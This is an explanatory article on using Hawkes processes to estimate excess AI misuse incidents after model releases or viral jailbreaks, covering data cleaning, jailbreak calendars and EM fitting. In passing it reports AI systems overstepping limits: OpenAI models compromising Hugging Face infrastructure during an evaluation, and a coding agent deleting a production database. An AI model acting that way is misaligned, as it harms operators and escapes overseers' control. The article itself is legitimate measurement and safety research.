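# Estimating excess AI misuse incidents after a model release or viral jailbreak with Hawkes processes

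## What the model estimates and how it works

A Hawkes process is a statistical model of events over time in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use it to study earthquakes and their aftershocks, and financial economists use it to study trades that set off other trades. It can also help estimate how many additional AI misuse incidents happen because of a model release or a viral jailbreak, and how long the increase lasts. A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI system to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A misuse incident here means one occasion on which a person uses an AI system to cause or attempt harm, counted once no matter how many news stories describe it.

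A recent case involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, illustrates the difficulty. The Independent reported in *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* that on December 29, 2025, users gained a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, up to January 8, when X limited the feature to paying users.

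Subtraction gives about 4.1 million extra images, but this figure doesn't measure excess misuse. Many of the images were harmless. Conger and colleagues reviewed 525,000 of them and conservatively estimated that 41 percent contained sexualized imagery of women. Subtraction also assumes that, without Musk's posts, the second nine days would have looked like the first, although the editing feature was only two days old and its use might well have grown anyway. It is even harder to estimate how long the excess lasted. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled about 50,000 conversations in which Grok produced an image between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and found non-consensual sexualized images of real people in about 3 percent. The abuse had therefore not stopped, but we can't calculate a rate of decay from the 41 and 3 percent figures because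 they are shares of different things.

### From independent events to self-exciting ones

The simplest model of such a record is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a given rate. If incidents arrive at 2 per day, an average week contains 14, and an incident on Monday doesn't change the chance of one on Tuesday. The rate may vary over time, for example with the number of users, as long as it doesn't depend on earlier incidents. With a constant rate, some incidents cluster by chance, but large clusters are rare. At 2 per day, a week with 30 or more incidents would occur about once in 7,000 weeks.

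A Hawkes process adds a memory. Its central quantity is the intensity, the expected number of incidents per day at a given moment, given everything recorded before it:

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ g(t − tᵢ), summed over all incidents with tᵢ < t

Here λ(t) is the intensity at time t, and the background rate μ(t) is the part of it not caused by earlier incidents. Each tᵢ is the date of one earlier incident, so t − tᵢ is the number of days since it happened. The triggering kernel g(u) is the extra intensity that one incident adds u days after it happens. It is never negative, and it is zero before the incident because an incident can't trigger earlier ones. *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (Hawkes, 1971) used a constant background rate, but later versions of the model let it vary over time.

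As an example with invented numbers, suppose μ is 2 per day and g(u) = 0.25e^(−0.5u), which starts at 0.25 and halves about every 1.4 days. If the record holds two incidents, one from yesterday and one from three days ago, yesterday's adds 0.15 to the current intensity and the older one adds 0.06, bringing it to 2.21 per day. A new incident now would raise the intensity by another 0.25, after which it would start to fall again.

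### The family tree

The area under g is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of further incidents that one incident directly triggers. For the curve above, n is 0.25 divided by 0.5, or one half.

The name comes from a second description of the same process. Hawkes and Oakes showed in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process* (1974) that any self-exciting process with a finite intensity and stable statistical properties is equivalent to a population of immigrants and their descendants. The immigrants are background incidents, which arrive independently at the rate μ. Every incident, whether immigrant or descendant, has a random number of direct offspring, n on average, after delays that follow the shape of g. The families overlap in time, and the record contains only the dates of the incidents, not which incidents descend from which.

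A founder has on average n children, n² grandchildren, n³ great-grandchildren and so on. Counting the founder, the average family size is 1 + n + n² + …, which equals 1/(1 − n) when n is below 1. With n = 0.5, the founder has on average 0.5 children, 0.25 grandchildren and 0.125 great-grandchildren, and the average family has 2 members. With n = 0.9, the generations shrink more slowly (0.9, 0.81, 0.73), and the average family has 10 members.

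Family sizes are very unevenly distributed around these averages. *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007) gives the probability that a family has exactly k members as e^(−kn)(kn)^(k−1)/k!. For k = 1 this is e^(−n), so at n = 0.9 about 41 percent of families consist of the founder alone. The average is still ten because a few families are very large, and the standard deviation is 30. One burst after one release is therefore weak evidence about n, because the same n can produce a single incident or, occasionally, a hundred.

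### The long-run rate, and what happens when n reaches 1

Suppose the background is constant and the process has settled down to some average rate m. Incidents then happen m times a day, and each contributes n further incidents over its lifetime, so triggering accounts for n × m incidents a day. Add the background and the total has to come back to m:

m = μ + nm, which gives m = μ/(1 − n)

The family tree gives the same total rate, since μ founders a day, each with a family averaging 1/(1 − n) members including the founder, make μ/(1 − n) incidents a day. A background rate of 2 incidents per day gives a total of 4 per day at n = 0.5 and 20 per day at n = 0.9. The first equation also shows that triggered incidents make up a fraction n of the total. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), a study of high-frequency financial data,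 therefore uses n to measure how much of a system's activity is triggered internally.

The formula is sensitive to small errors in n when n is close to 1. An error that moves n from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the long-run rate from 4 to about 4.4, but one that moves it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the rate from 20 to 40. Any estimate of how many incidents a release eventually leads to is sensitive in the same way.

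At n = 1, each incident directly triggers one more on average, and the equation has no finite solution. If the exponential kernel keeps the decay used above but has twice the height, the expected rate rises by one incident per day every day and never levels off. Above 1, the growth is exponential. At n = 1.2, with the same decay, the expected rate eventually doubles about once a week. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, give n < 1 as the exact condition for the process to have a finite mean and be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time.

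Misuse cannot grow without limit, because only so many people are inclined to try a given trick. The plain model has no such limit, but *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) adds one by assuming a finite population, as in epidemic modeling. A fitted branching ratio n above 1 may therefore describe the first days of a burst well but be useless for forecasting the following month. The background rate also changes in practice, since AI use has grown so fast. The expected rate m then varies over time and solves m(t) = μ(t) + ∫g(u)m(t − u)du, but the branching ratio keeps its meaning.

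### Leaving the shape of the kernel open

Everything so far holds for any kernel with the right area, but fitting the model requires choosing which shapes g may take. Most applications assume an exponential curve. Laub and colleagues attribute its popularity largely to convenience. With exponential decay, a computer only has to keep track of the present intensity and the time since the last event, so the work grows in proportion to the number of events rather than with its square, as it does for a general kernel. Seismologists prefer a power law, which falls steeply at first and then has a very long tail, because the aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more.

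A nonparametric fit assumes neither. It learns the shape of g from the data. Lima (2020), in *Hawkes Processes Modeling, Inference and Control*, describes the usual device, a grid of time intervals on each of which g is flat. One might allow one height for the first day after an incident, another for days 1 to 3, another for days 3 to 7 and a last one for days 7 to 14. If the heights came out at 0.19, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 per day, multiplying each by the width of its step and adding up would give n = 0.5. (The term is slightly misleading, as the heights are parameters too. There are simply enough of them that no formula dictates the curve.)

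The choice of kernel matters for misuse because part of the question is how long the excess lasts. An exponential kernel is always highest at the instant of the incident and shrinks by a fixed proportion per day. Copycats may behave differently. Someone who reads about a scam might need a week to set up his own, which would put a hump in the curve. An analyst who assumes the exponential is therefore assuming part of the answer about duration. Estimating several heights instead allows for a hump but takes more data than estimating the exponential's two numbers, which matters for estimating the background rate and the decay curve. Some assumptions remain whatever the grid, in particular that every incident has the same kernel and that the effects of separate incidents add up.

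### Why the plain model does not answer the question

The equation for λ(t) has two terms, one for the background rate and one for past incidents, and neither includes a release. Lima gives the rule for assigning an incident a parent, in which each candidate's probability is its share of the intensity. If an incident happens in the earlier example, when the intensity is 2.21 per day, the background gets 90.6 percent, yesterday's incident 6.9 percent and the older one 2.5 percent. These shares always add up to 100 percent, so a jailbreak that went viral that morning would get none, even if it was the actual cause.

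Whether the model attributes a burst to the background or to contagion (one incident causing another) depends on how freely the background rate can vary. Suppose 30 people see the jailbreak and independently try it within a week. If the analyst holds μ constant at 2 per day, only a larger g can explain the cluster, and the fit will show contagion where there was none. If μ(t) can vary from week to week, it will rise during the burst, and the model will count the 30 incidents as background. The background therefore includes whatever the model doesn't attribute to earlier incidents. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018), which fitted Hawkes processes to meme posts on five online communities, explicitly includes in its background rate memes that arrived from communities outside the model.

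The excess count is the expected number of incidents with the release minus the expected number without it. Neither the background count nor the triggered count gives this number. Suppose the 30 incidents do inspire imitators, with n = 0.5. They then lead to 30 more on average, so the excess is 60. Half of the excess is labeled background and half triggered, and both labels also include incidents that would have happened without the release.

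Hawkes compared his process with one in which events are independent but the underlying rate varies randomly. He showed that with exponential decay, the two can have the same average rate and the same correlations between events at every time lag, so no method that uses only those quantities can tell them apart. Clustering alone is therefore poor evidence of contagion, though methods that use more of the data may still distinguish the two processes.

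The same paper offers a starting point for a remedy. One section covers a process with a "known exciter", a second series of events with known dates that influences the first series but is not influenced by it. A calendar of releases and jailbreaks fits that description only roughly, because companies do respond to misuse, as X did on January 8. The release term, s(u), is the extra intensity that a release or jailbreak in this calendar adds directly, u days after it happens.

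### Where the model came from, and what exists for AI misuse

Hawkes proposed the process as a theoretical model and suggested it might be used for epidemics, failures in complex equipment such as computers, neuron firing and particle emission. He later recalled, in a remark quoted by Laub and colleagues, that it did not cause much excitement. Seismologists began using it to model aftershocks in the late 1970s, and finance probably accounts for much of its spread in the last twenty years. Criminologists have applied it to events that provoke retaliation or imitation. For example, Diouane and Silver (2026) fitted a two-type version to mass shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2024 to see whether the death or survival of one attacker affects what happens to the next.

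As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a Hawkes process to AI misuse incidents. The evidence on how the method behaves therefore comes from simulations and from studies of cyberattacks, finance, epidemics and crime, and the evidence on AI misuse comes from studies that used simpler methods.

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) comes closest to estimating the excess after a release. It fits straight lines to weekly reports of malicious internet addresses before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, to measure any jump or change in slope. Reports jumped by 1.12 million a week (95 percent interval 625,000 to 1.61 million), roughly a quarter above the earlier trend. The gap then narrowed by about 16,700 a week, which would close it in about 67 weeks, but that slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is unclear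 how long the excess lasted. Reports of cryptocurrency scams also jumped, by 722 a week, and that gap kept widening. Both counts include abuse that did not involve AI, and the jumps include the effects of anything else that changed in late 2022. Fitting straight lines also cannot separate people who took up the new tool from people who copied them.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) similarly estimates the effect of an intervention by comparing the observed fall in jailbreak prompts after a June update with a projection of the earlier upward trend. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the accuracy of the projection.

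The closest modeling of AI incident records is by Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. For fraud and other harms involving deepfakes, they adjusted the counts for the spread of the software and for public attention, then searched for dates when the level of the series shifted. This method can identify a lasting increase in a harm and the month it began, but it has no kernel, so it cannot show whether incidents led to further incidents. The researchers also judged their models inadequate for determining risk without a panel of experts to interpret them.

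## Preparing the incident record and the calendar of releases

Abraham and colleagues also tried Hawkes processes, but dropped them because the incidents were too sparse for a reliable fit. Their deepfake series had 296 incidents over more than eight years, or about three a month. An analyst can lengthen a series by pooling different harms or counting incidents more loosely, but the model treats every date as the same kind of event. Many of the mistakes that make independent incidents look contagious therefore happen before fitting.

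### Choosing the harm and the systems

The model fits one kernel to every incident in the list, so the list should contain one kind of harm, or a few that people might plausibly copy from one another. The AI Incident Database covers much more than that. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. They include 27 cases of scams and impersonation, 25 of political influence, 12 of synthetic sexual imagery, 18 involving robotaxis and other physical machines, and 19 failures in legal, journalistic and other formal records, such as invented citations. In most cases in the last two groups, nobody was trying to do harm.

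Narrowing the list by AI system is harder. A release should mainly affect misuse of the released model, so ideally the analyst would keep only incidents involving that model. But according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), more than a third of the incidents reported since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. The victim of a fake investment video, for example, rarely learns which tool produced it. It is usually more practical to define the series by the harm and allow any release to affect it, but the series then includes misuse of every other model, which makes a real effect harder to see.

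### What the sources record, and how soon

The AI Incident Database relies on news coverage, which its editors consolidate into incidents. By the end of July 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1,618. Additions are speeding up. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 148 from May to July 2026. But the pace partly reflects what the editors choose to research. When fake videos appeared around an election in Kosovo, Atherton worked backward through the local press to find earlier cases. Fifteen of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, and eight of those are dated May 2026. Some of that cluster is real, since an election was approaching, but the search made it larger.

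The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is faster and much larger. Software groups news articles into events and writes the summaries. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly 1,900 more than in mid-September. Many aren't incidents in any ordinary sense. For example, one September entry is a bank chief executive's warning about job losses. The software also sometimes merges separate events or splits a single one. One entry combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with a copyright lawsuit, while two entries on consecutive days cover Anthropic's account of how people had misused its Claude models.

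The threat reports in which AI companies describe misuse they have detected are the best evidence of which model someone used, because the companies can see users' conversations and journalists can't. But a company publishes many cases at once, on a date of its choosing. The AI Incident Database dates a Chinese state-linked espionage operation that used Claude Code to November 13, 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for that winter. Anthropic disclosed the operation that month, after intercepting it. An analyst who uses publication dates will turn every threat report into a burst of simultaneous incidents.

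Official reports have clearer rules, but few are suitable here. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law require companies to report only the most serious incidents. Ordinary abuse reports, such as the reports of malicious internet addresses Luu and Samuel analyzed, arrive in large numbers every week but generally don't show whether anyone used AI.

Incident counts based on news coverage can differ widely from those in a compulsory record. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The official record had up to 22 collisions a month, while the database had at most 4 incidents. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and shifting the dates to allow for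 slow reporting raised it to no more than 0.20. These are accidents, and the two records don't cover exactly the same events. Still, misuse is easier to hide than a car crash, so there is little reason to expect news coverage to track it better. Correcting for missing and late reports is a separate step.

### Counting each incident once

Suppose an analyst mistakenly loads the 5,300 reports that the AI Incident Database held in October 2025 instead of its 1,200 incidents, and suppose the incidents themselves are completely independent. Each incident then looks like a family, with the first report as its founder and the later reports as descendants. Because triggered events make up a fraction n of the total, the apparent branching ratio is

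n = 1 − 1,200/5,300 = 0.77

The average family would have 4.4 members, which is the average number of reports per incident. A fit might give a somewhat different figure, depending on how the reports are spread over time, but more data wouldn't remove the error. The same calculation gives an n of 0.73 for the deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied (1,114 reports) and 0.87 for their 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents (565 reports). The vehicle figure is higher because those incidents get more coverage, not because they are more contagious. Where there is real contagion, duplicates exaggerate it. With a true n of 0.5 and 4.4 reports per incident, the apparent n would be 0.89.

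Removing duplicates takes explicit rules. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) describes the rules used for a catalog of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools and accounts. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records. If they had been left in, the duplicates alone would have produced an apparent branching ratio n of 0.19.

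Merging too many cases can remove the copycat incidents that the triggering kernel is supposed to describe. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* page, the editors group a new case under a known one as a "variant" when both have the same causes, harms and AI system. This is sensible for a catalog, but copycat incidents can meet the same criteria, so the rule would delete them from the data if applied strictly. For a Hawkes fit, it is better to separate incidents by who acted. Further reports or victims of the same campaign then belong to the existing incident, while another person using the same trick counts as a new one.

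Under this rule, the deepfake advertisements that defrauded 5,000 Swedish investors can remain a single incident if one group ran them, with the number of victims kept in a separate field. The Grok images can't be treated as a single incident because thousands of people made their own requests, yet the database has only one entry for them. One estimate quoted by Booth put the rate at 6,700 sexualized images an hour. An analyst would need data from the platform to study that episode.

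### Separating misuse from tests and agent failures

A record can also show a burst after a release even when misuse hasn't changed, because researchers test new models as soon as they come out. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* describes a test by the security company NeuralTrust two days after xAI launched Grok-4 in July 2025. The OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* describes the company's test of OpenAI's GPT-5 that August. The OECD's monitor lists both tests as AI incidents. Entry 1238 in the AI Incident Database, mentioned above, is also a test, by NBC News journalists. If a harm normally produces 14 incidents a week and researchers publish five tests in the week after a release, the count rises by 36 percent with no additional misuse.

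The databases' own labels don't solve the problem. An automated classifier placed the NBC test under "Malicious Actors & Misuse" but marked its intent as unintentional. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Under that distinction, the Grok-4 test is an incident. The OECD lists the case of an Argentine 15-year-old who used ChatGPT to plan a school attack as a hazard, because police intervened in time. Because misuse includes attempts, an analyst studying it would want to keep the school case and drop the Grok-4 test.

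Kumar and colleagues offer a more useful classification, because they record separately how an event came to light and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. Their catalog leaves out deepfakes, so it can't replace the broader databases, but it shows how much the distinction matters:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
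| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only the first row clearly corresponds to misuse. A series built from the whole catalog would mostly track the work of security researchers.

The record should also exclude failures with no attacker, even though they cause real harm. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) concerns an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. Nobody misused the agent, and the incident is unlikely to be copied. Atherton's grouping puts agent failures and attacks in the same category, which includes both a ransomware operation and a case in which OpenAI's models compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Separating the failures from the attacks therefore requires reading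 the entries. Such failures may well increase after a release, but they belong in a separate series.

People learn from a published test that a safeguard can fail, and sometimes how, so the test's date belongs in the calendar of possible causes.

### Choosing and repairing the dates

An incident has at least three dates: when it happened, when someone first reported it and when it entered the database. The entry date is useless for estimating excess incidents after a release or jailbreak. Atherton lists 148 incidents as added between May and July 2026. Of the 144 that have a date, only 56 happened in that period, and two are dated January 1, 2020.

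The date of the event is the natural choice for the model. It also helps to record the date of the first report, because a copycat who learns of a scam from the news can't react before the story appears. If the delay between event and report varies a lot, the kernel will partly reflect how quickly journalists report incidents.

Most records are no more precise than a day. Incidents on the same day therefore have no known order, but the standard model assumes that no two events happen at the same moment. The analyst can add a random time of day to each incident or fit a version of the model that uses daily counts. Neither method can show whether one incident triggered another within hours, so the first step of a nonparametric kernel shouldn't be shorter than a day.

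Incidents dated only to the month cause more trouble because they are often recorded with what looks like an exact date, the first of the month. Eighteen of the 144 dates fall on the first, when about five would be expected by chance. Some are real, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance on March 1, but many are probably placeholders. Keeping the placeholders creates false same-day clusters and a false bump in the kernel at about 30 days. Deleting them could disproportionately remove long-running scams, which seldom have a clear first day.

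When an incident's date is known only to the month, the analyst can reasonably assign it a random day in that month, fit the model, and repeat this many times to see how much the estimates change. This works only if a small minority of incidents have such vague dates, because random days blur any short-term triggering. If most dates are vague, the analyst should use monthly counts and not try to measure a decay that takes days.

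### Building the calendar

"Release date" and "jailbreak date" can each refer to several different days. These days can be far apart, as they were for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities and extra safeguards on them. The chronology comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

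| Kind of date | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| First private progress on a jailbreak | Before June 9, by testers at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Announcement | June 9 |
| General access | June 9 |
| Private report of a bypass by Amazon researchers | By June 12; exact date not public |
| Withdrawal | June 12, after a US government directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time |
| Patch | Announced June 30, when the government lifted its export controls |
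| Renewed access | July 1 on Anthropic's own products, later on other companies' cloud platforms |
| Public circulation of the bypass | None in Anthropic's account |
| Open weights | None |

An analyst who entered only "release, June 9" and counted incidents for the next 30 days would include 18 full days when the public couldn't use the model. The model's return on July 1 needs its own entry and differs from the launch because Anthropic had added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A developer can't withdraw a model with open weights, which anyone can download and keep, so its effect on misuse may have no clear end.

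The difference between private and public knowledge of a jailbreak matters most for copycats. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks partly by "diffusion", which ranges from a method known to one sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can find. Only the people who hold a private method can use it, so a viral jailbreak's effect should be measured from the date the method starts to circulate. For Fable 5 there is no such date. The public did learn from news of the government's directive that a bypass existed, so an analyst could enter June 12 as a publicity event, but that is a different kind of cause from the circulation of the method itself.

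The calendar should also record how severe each jailbreak was. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. CNAS, writing before Anthropic published that finding, described the severity as contested. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, and there is no reason to expect a burst of incidents. The analyst should record such judgments and settle the list of events before looking at the incident counts. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to include only the jailbreaks that happened to be followed by a burst. The calendar should also include other companies' releases, even though their effects may overlap.

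### Adjusting for exposure

More people using AI means more opportunities to misuse it, even if no individual becomes more likely to do so. This amount of use, or number of users, is the exposure. The simplest adjustment makes it a multiplier of the background rate:

μ(t) = r × E(t)

E(t) is the exposure at time t and r is the background rate per unit of exposure. With 10 million users and 0.2 background incidents a day per million, μ is 2 a day. If the number of users doubles, μ rises to 4. Abraham and colleagues use the same idea in their deepfake model and call it a "log-offset", because multiplying a rate is the same as adding to its logarithm. Without the adjustment, an analyst can mistake a rise in incidents caused by growing use for contagion.

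Miles driven are a good measure of exposure for autonomous vehicles. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 per million. Monthly counts were flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the decline wasn't statistically significant. Deepfakes have no comparable measure, so they used the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving less weight to older interest. After they adjusted for this and for media attention, the main shift in the series came in March 2022, whereas the raw counts surged only in 2023. Because the adjustments change the result this much, it depends heavily on how well GitHub popularity approximates exposure.

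Exposure is also hard to measure for commercial chatbots. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure measures access, which may differ greatly from actual use. Use probably also changed with the terms. After the model returned, many subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it through July 7 and then had to pay separately. The suspension didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so the exposure for a series covering all AI-assisted cyberattacks may barely have changed in June.

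A release can bring in new users, which affects the choice of exposure E(t). Suppose a release doubles the number of users and misuse per user stays the same, so background incidents rise from 2 a day to 4. If E(t) is the actual number of users, the expected count is 4 a day and the excess is zero. If E(t) is an estimate of how many users there would have been without the release, the expected count is 2 a day and the excess is 2 a day. The excess count requires this estimate, but actual exposure is useful for checking whether misuse per user went up.

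## Estimating the background rate and the decay curve from the data

An analyst with a clean list of dated incidents still has to estimate the background rate μ and the triggering kernel g, and the dates don't show which incident inspired which. If the analyst knew that, the number of background incidents divided by the length of the record would give μ, and the delays between parents and children would give g. Conversely, an analyst who knew μ and g could calculate the probability of each possible parent, as in the earlier example where the background had a probability of 90.6 percent. Since neither the parents nor the parameters are known, the standard method starts from a guess at μ and g, uses it to assign parents, re-estimates μ and g from the assignments, and repeats.

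### The expectation-maximization algorithm

Marsan and Lengliné (2008), in *Extending Earthquakes’ Reach Through Cascading*, used this procedure to work out which earthquakes had triggered which without assuming a formula for the decay. The general approach is called expectation-maximization, or EM. Bonnet and Sangnier (2025), in *Nonparametric estimation of Hawkes processes with RKHSs*, credit Erik Lewis and George Mohler with introducing the EM technique that many nonparametric Hawkes methods use. With a stepwise g, it works as follows:

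1. Choose starting values for μ and for the height of g on each step. They should all be above zero, because the algorithm can never raise a height that starts at zero.
2. For each incident i, calculate the probability that it belongs to the background, μ/λ(tᵢ), and the probability that each earlier incident j triggered it, g(tᵢ − tⱼ)/λ(tᵢ).
3. Treat the probabilities as fractions of an incident and count them. The new μ is the sum of the background probabilities divided by the length of the record. The new height of g on a step is the sum of the probabilities for all pairs with a delay in that step, divided by the total time for which the record covers such delays, added up over all incidents.
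4. Return to step 2 with the new values, and stop when they hardly change.

The divisor for g corrects for offspring that fall after the record ends. If an incident happens two days before the end, the record can't contain any offspring that came more than two days after it. Zhang, Walder and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Non-parametric Bayesian Hawkes Processes*, therefore follow each incident only until the end of the record. Marsan and Lengliné divided by the number of earthquakes times the width of the step, as if they had observed every earthquake for the full period. This makes g too low in a short record, but it hardly mattered in their 19-year record, where direct aftershocks came within about two weeks.

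With the correction, each pass raises the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the dates, or leaves it unchanged:

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫λ(t)dt, with the integral running over the whole record

A high intensity at the times of incidents raises the log-likelihood through the sum, while a high intensity overall lowers it through the integral. Without the correction, the procedure only approximately maximizes the log-likelihood. Schoenberg, Gordon and Harrigan (2018), in *Analytic computation of nonparametric Marsan–Lengliné estimates for Hawkes point processes*, add that the large-sample properties of the original estimates are poorly understood.

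A stepwise g also makes the log-likelihood easier to maximize. If the step boundaries are fixed, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. An exponential kernel with an unknown decay rate doesn't have this guarantee, as Lemonnier and Vayatis (2014) point out in *Nonparametric Markovian Learning of Triggering Kernels*.

### One full pass

Suppose a 10-day record contains incidents on days 0, 1 and 6. The analyst guesses that μ is 0.2 per day and that g is 0.3 per day for delays under 2 days and 0.05 for delays of 2 to 7 days. The guess implies a branching ratio n of 2 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.85. Step 2 gives these probabilities:

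| Incident | Intensity | Background | Child of day 0 | Child of day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.2 | 1 | – | – |
| Day 1 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Day 6 | 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The background probabilities add up to 2.067 incidents in 10 days, so the new μ is 0.207 per day.

Only one pair has a delay under 2 days, and its probability is 0.6. The record covers the first 2 days after all three incidents, or 6 days in total, so the new height is 0.6/6 = 0.1. The two pairs with longer delays have a combined probability of 0.333. The range for these delays is 5 days long. The record covers all of it for the first two incidents but only 2 days of it for the third, because the record ends on day 10. That makes 12 days in total, so the new height is 0.333/12 = 0.028, and the new n is 2 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.028 = 0.34. Without the correction for the end of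 the record, the second divisor would be 15 and n would be 0.31.

This pass raises the log-likelihood from −7.91 to −7.10. The next two lower n to 0.20 and then 0.11. With more passes, n approaches zero and μ approaches 0.3 per day, the rate of three independent incidents in ten days. The estimated contagion in the early passes came from the starting guess, so an analyst who stops too soon can report a branching ratio that the data don't support.

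Marsan and Lengliné applied the method to 6,190 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in southern California and classed 19.5 percent as background. The share rose to 32 percent when they left out earthquakes below magnitude 4, and to 68 percent when they left out those below magnitude 5. Leaving out small earthquakes removes many of the parents, and their offspring then look like background. A misuse record with many missing incidents will have the same problem.

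They also found that direct triggering lasted about 10 to 15 days regardless of an earthquake's size, while the full sequence, including aftershocks of aftershocks, lasted longer after larger earthquakes. Likewise, g describes only the direct effect of one misuse incident, and the excess after a release can last much longer than that effect.

### Steps, smoothing and the maximum delay

Splitting a step of g in two can never lower the maximum likelihood, even if the extra detail is noise, so the number of steps can't be chosen by fit alone. *Nonparametric Bayesian estimation of multivariate Hawkes processes* (2018) credits Reynaud-Bouret and Schbath with an early method that penalizes the number of pieces in the curve, so an extra piece is kept only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. Later steps should be wider than early ones because fewer offspring arrive per day.

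Another option is to use many narrow steps and subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood for large differences between the heights of neighboring steps. A heavy penalty produces a smooth curve but can flatten a real peak on the first day, while a light one leaves bumps that look like delayed copycat incidents.

The analyst must also choose a maximum delay, beyond which g is zero. If it is 14 days, the model has to attribute a copycat who takes three weeks to the background or to some more recent incident. A longer maximum lets g pick up slow changes that have nothing to do with copying. It makes sense to try several values, such as 14, 30 and 60 days, and check whether n keeps growing as the maximum increases. If it does, g is probably fitting a slow trend as well as copying.

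The first incident in the record always gets a background probability of 1, because the record contains nothing earlier. The remedy is to include incidents from the preceding weeks as possible parents but leave them out of the likelihood.

### A constant or moving background

Marsan and Lengliné assumed that the background rate was constant over time, which is reasonable for earthquakes because tectonic plates move slowly. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq*, Lewis, Mohler and colleagues considered that assumption invalid for their data. It is also implausible for AI misuse, because the number of users has grown so much.

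EM can handle a background rate that changes over time with a small change to step 3. If the background is proportional to exposure, μ(t) = r × E(t), the new r is the sum of the background probabilities divided by the total exposure over the record. The analyst can also estimate a separate μ for each month, or spread each incident's background probability over the surrounding weeks with a bell-shaped curve, whose width is called the bandwidth. Ready-made software may not offer any of these options. For example, the EM program from X-DataInitiative returns one background value for each series.

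The bandwidth determines how freely the background can vary, and therefore how much of a burst counts as contagion. If it is very narrow, the background spikes at every incident and leaves nothing for g to explain. A sensible starting point is a bandwidth well above the longest delay in g, such as one or two months for a 14-day maximum. *Modeling and Applications of Discrete-Time Hawkes Processes* (Brisley, 2025) takes a complementary approach, holding g closer to zero at long delays so that slow trends are attributed to the background.

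Even a flexible background usually has to be smooth. *Nonparametric Inference for Hawkes Processes with a Stochastic Baseline* proves that its estimates behave well in large samples when the background varies randomly, provided it changes gradually and the tail of g isn't too heavy. But a model release can raise misuse overnight. A smooth background would spread that jump over the weeks before and after, so the Hawkes model still needs the release term.

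### Choosing the settings with held-out data

To compare settings, the analyst can fit the model to one part of the record and calculate the log-likelihood of a held-out period, which is the sum of log λ(tᵢ) over the period's incidents minus the integral of λ over the period. Earlier incidents stay in the history because they may have had children in the held-out period. This period should be a continuous block of time, because holding out randomly chosen incidents would separate parents from their children and make contagion look weaker.

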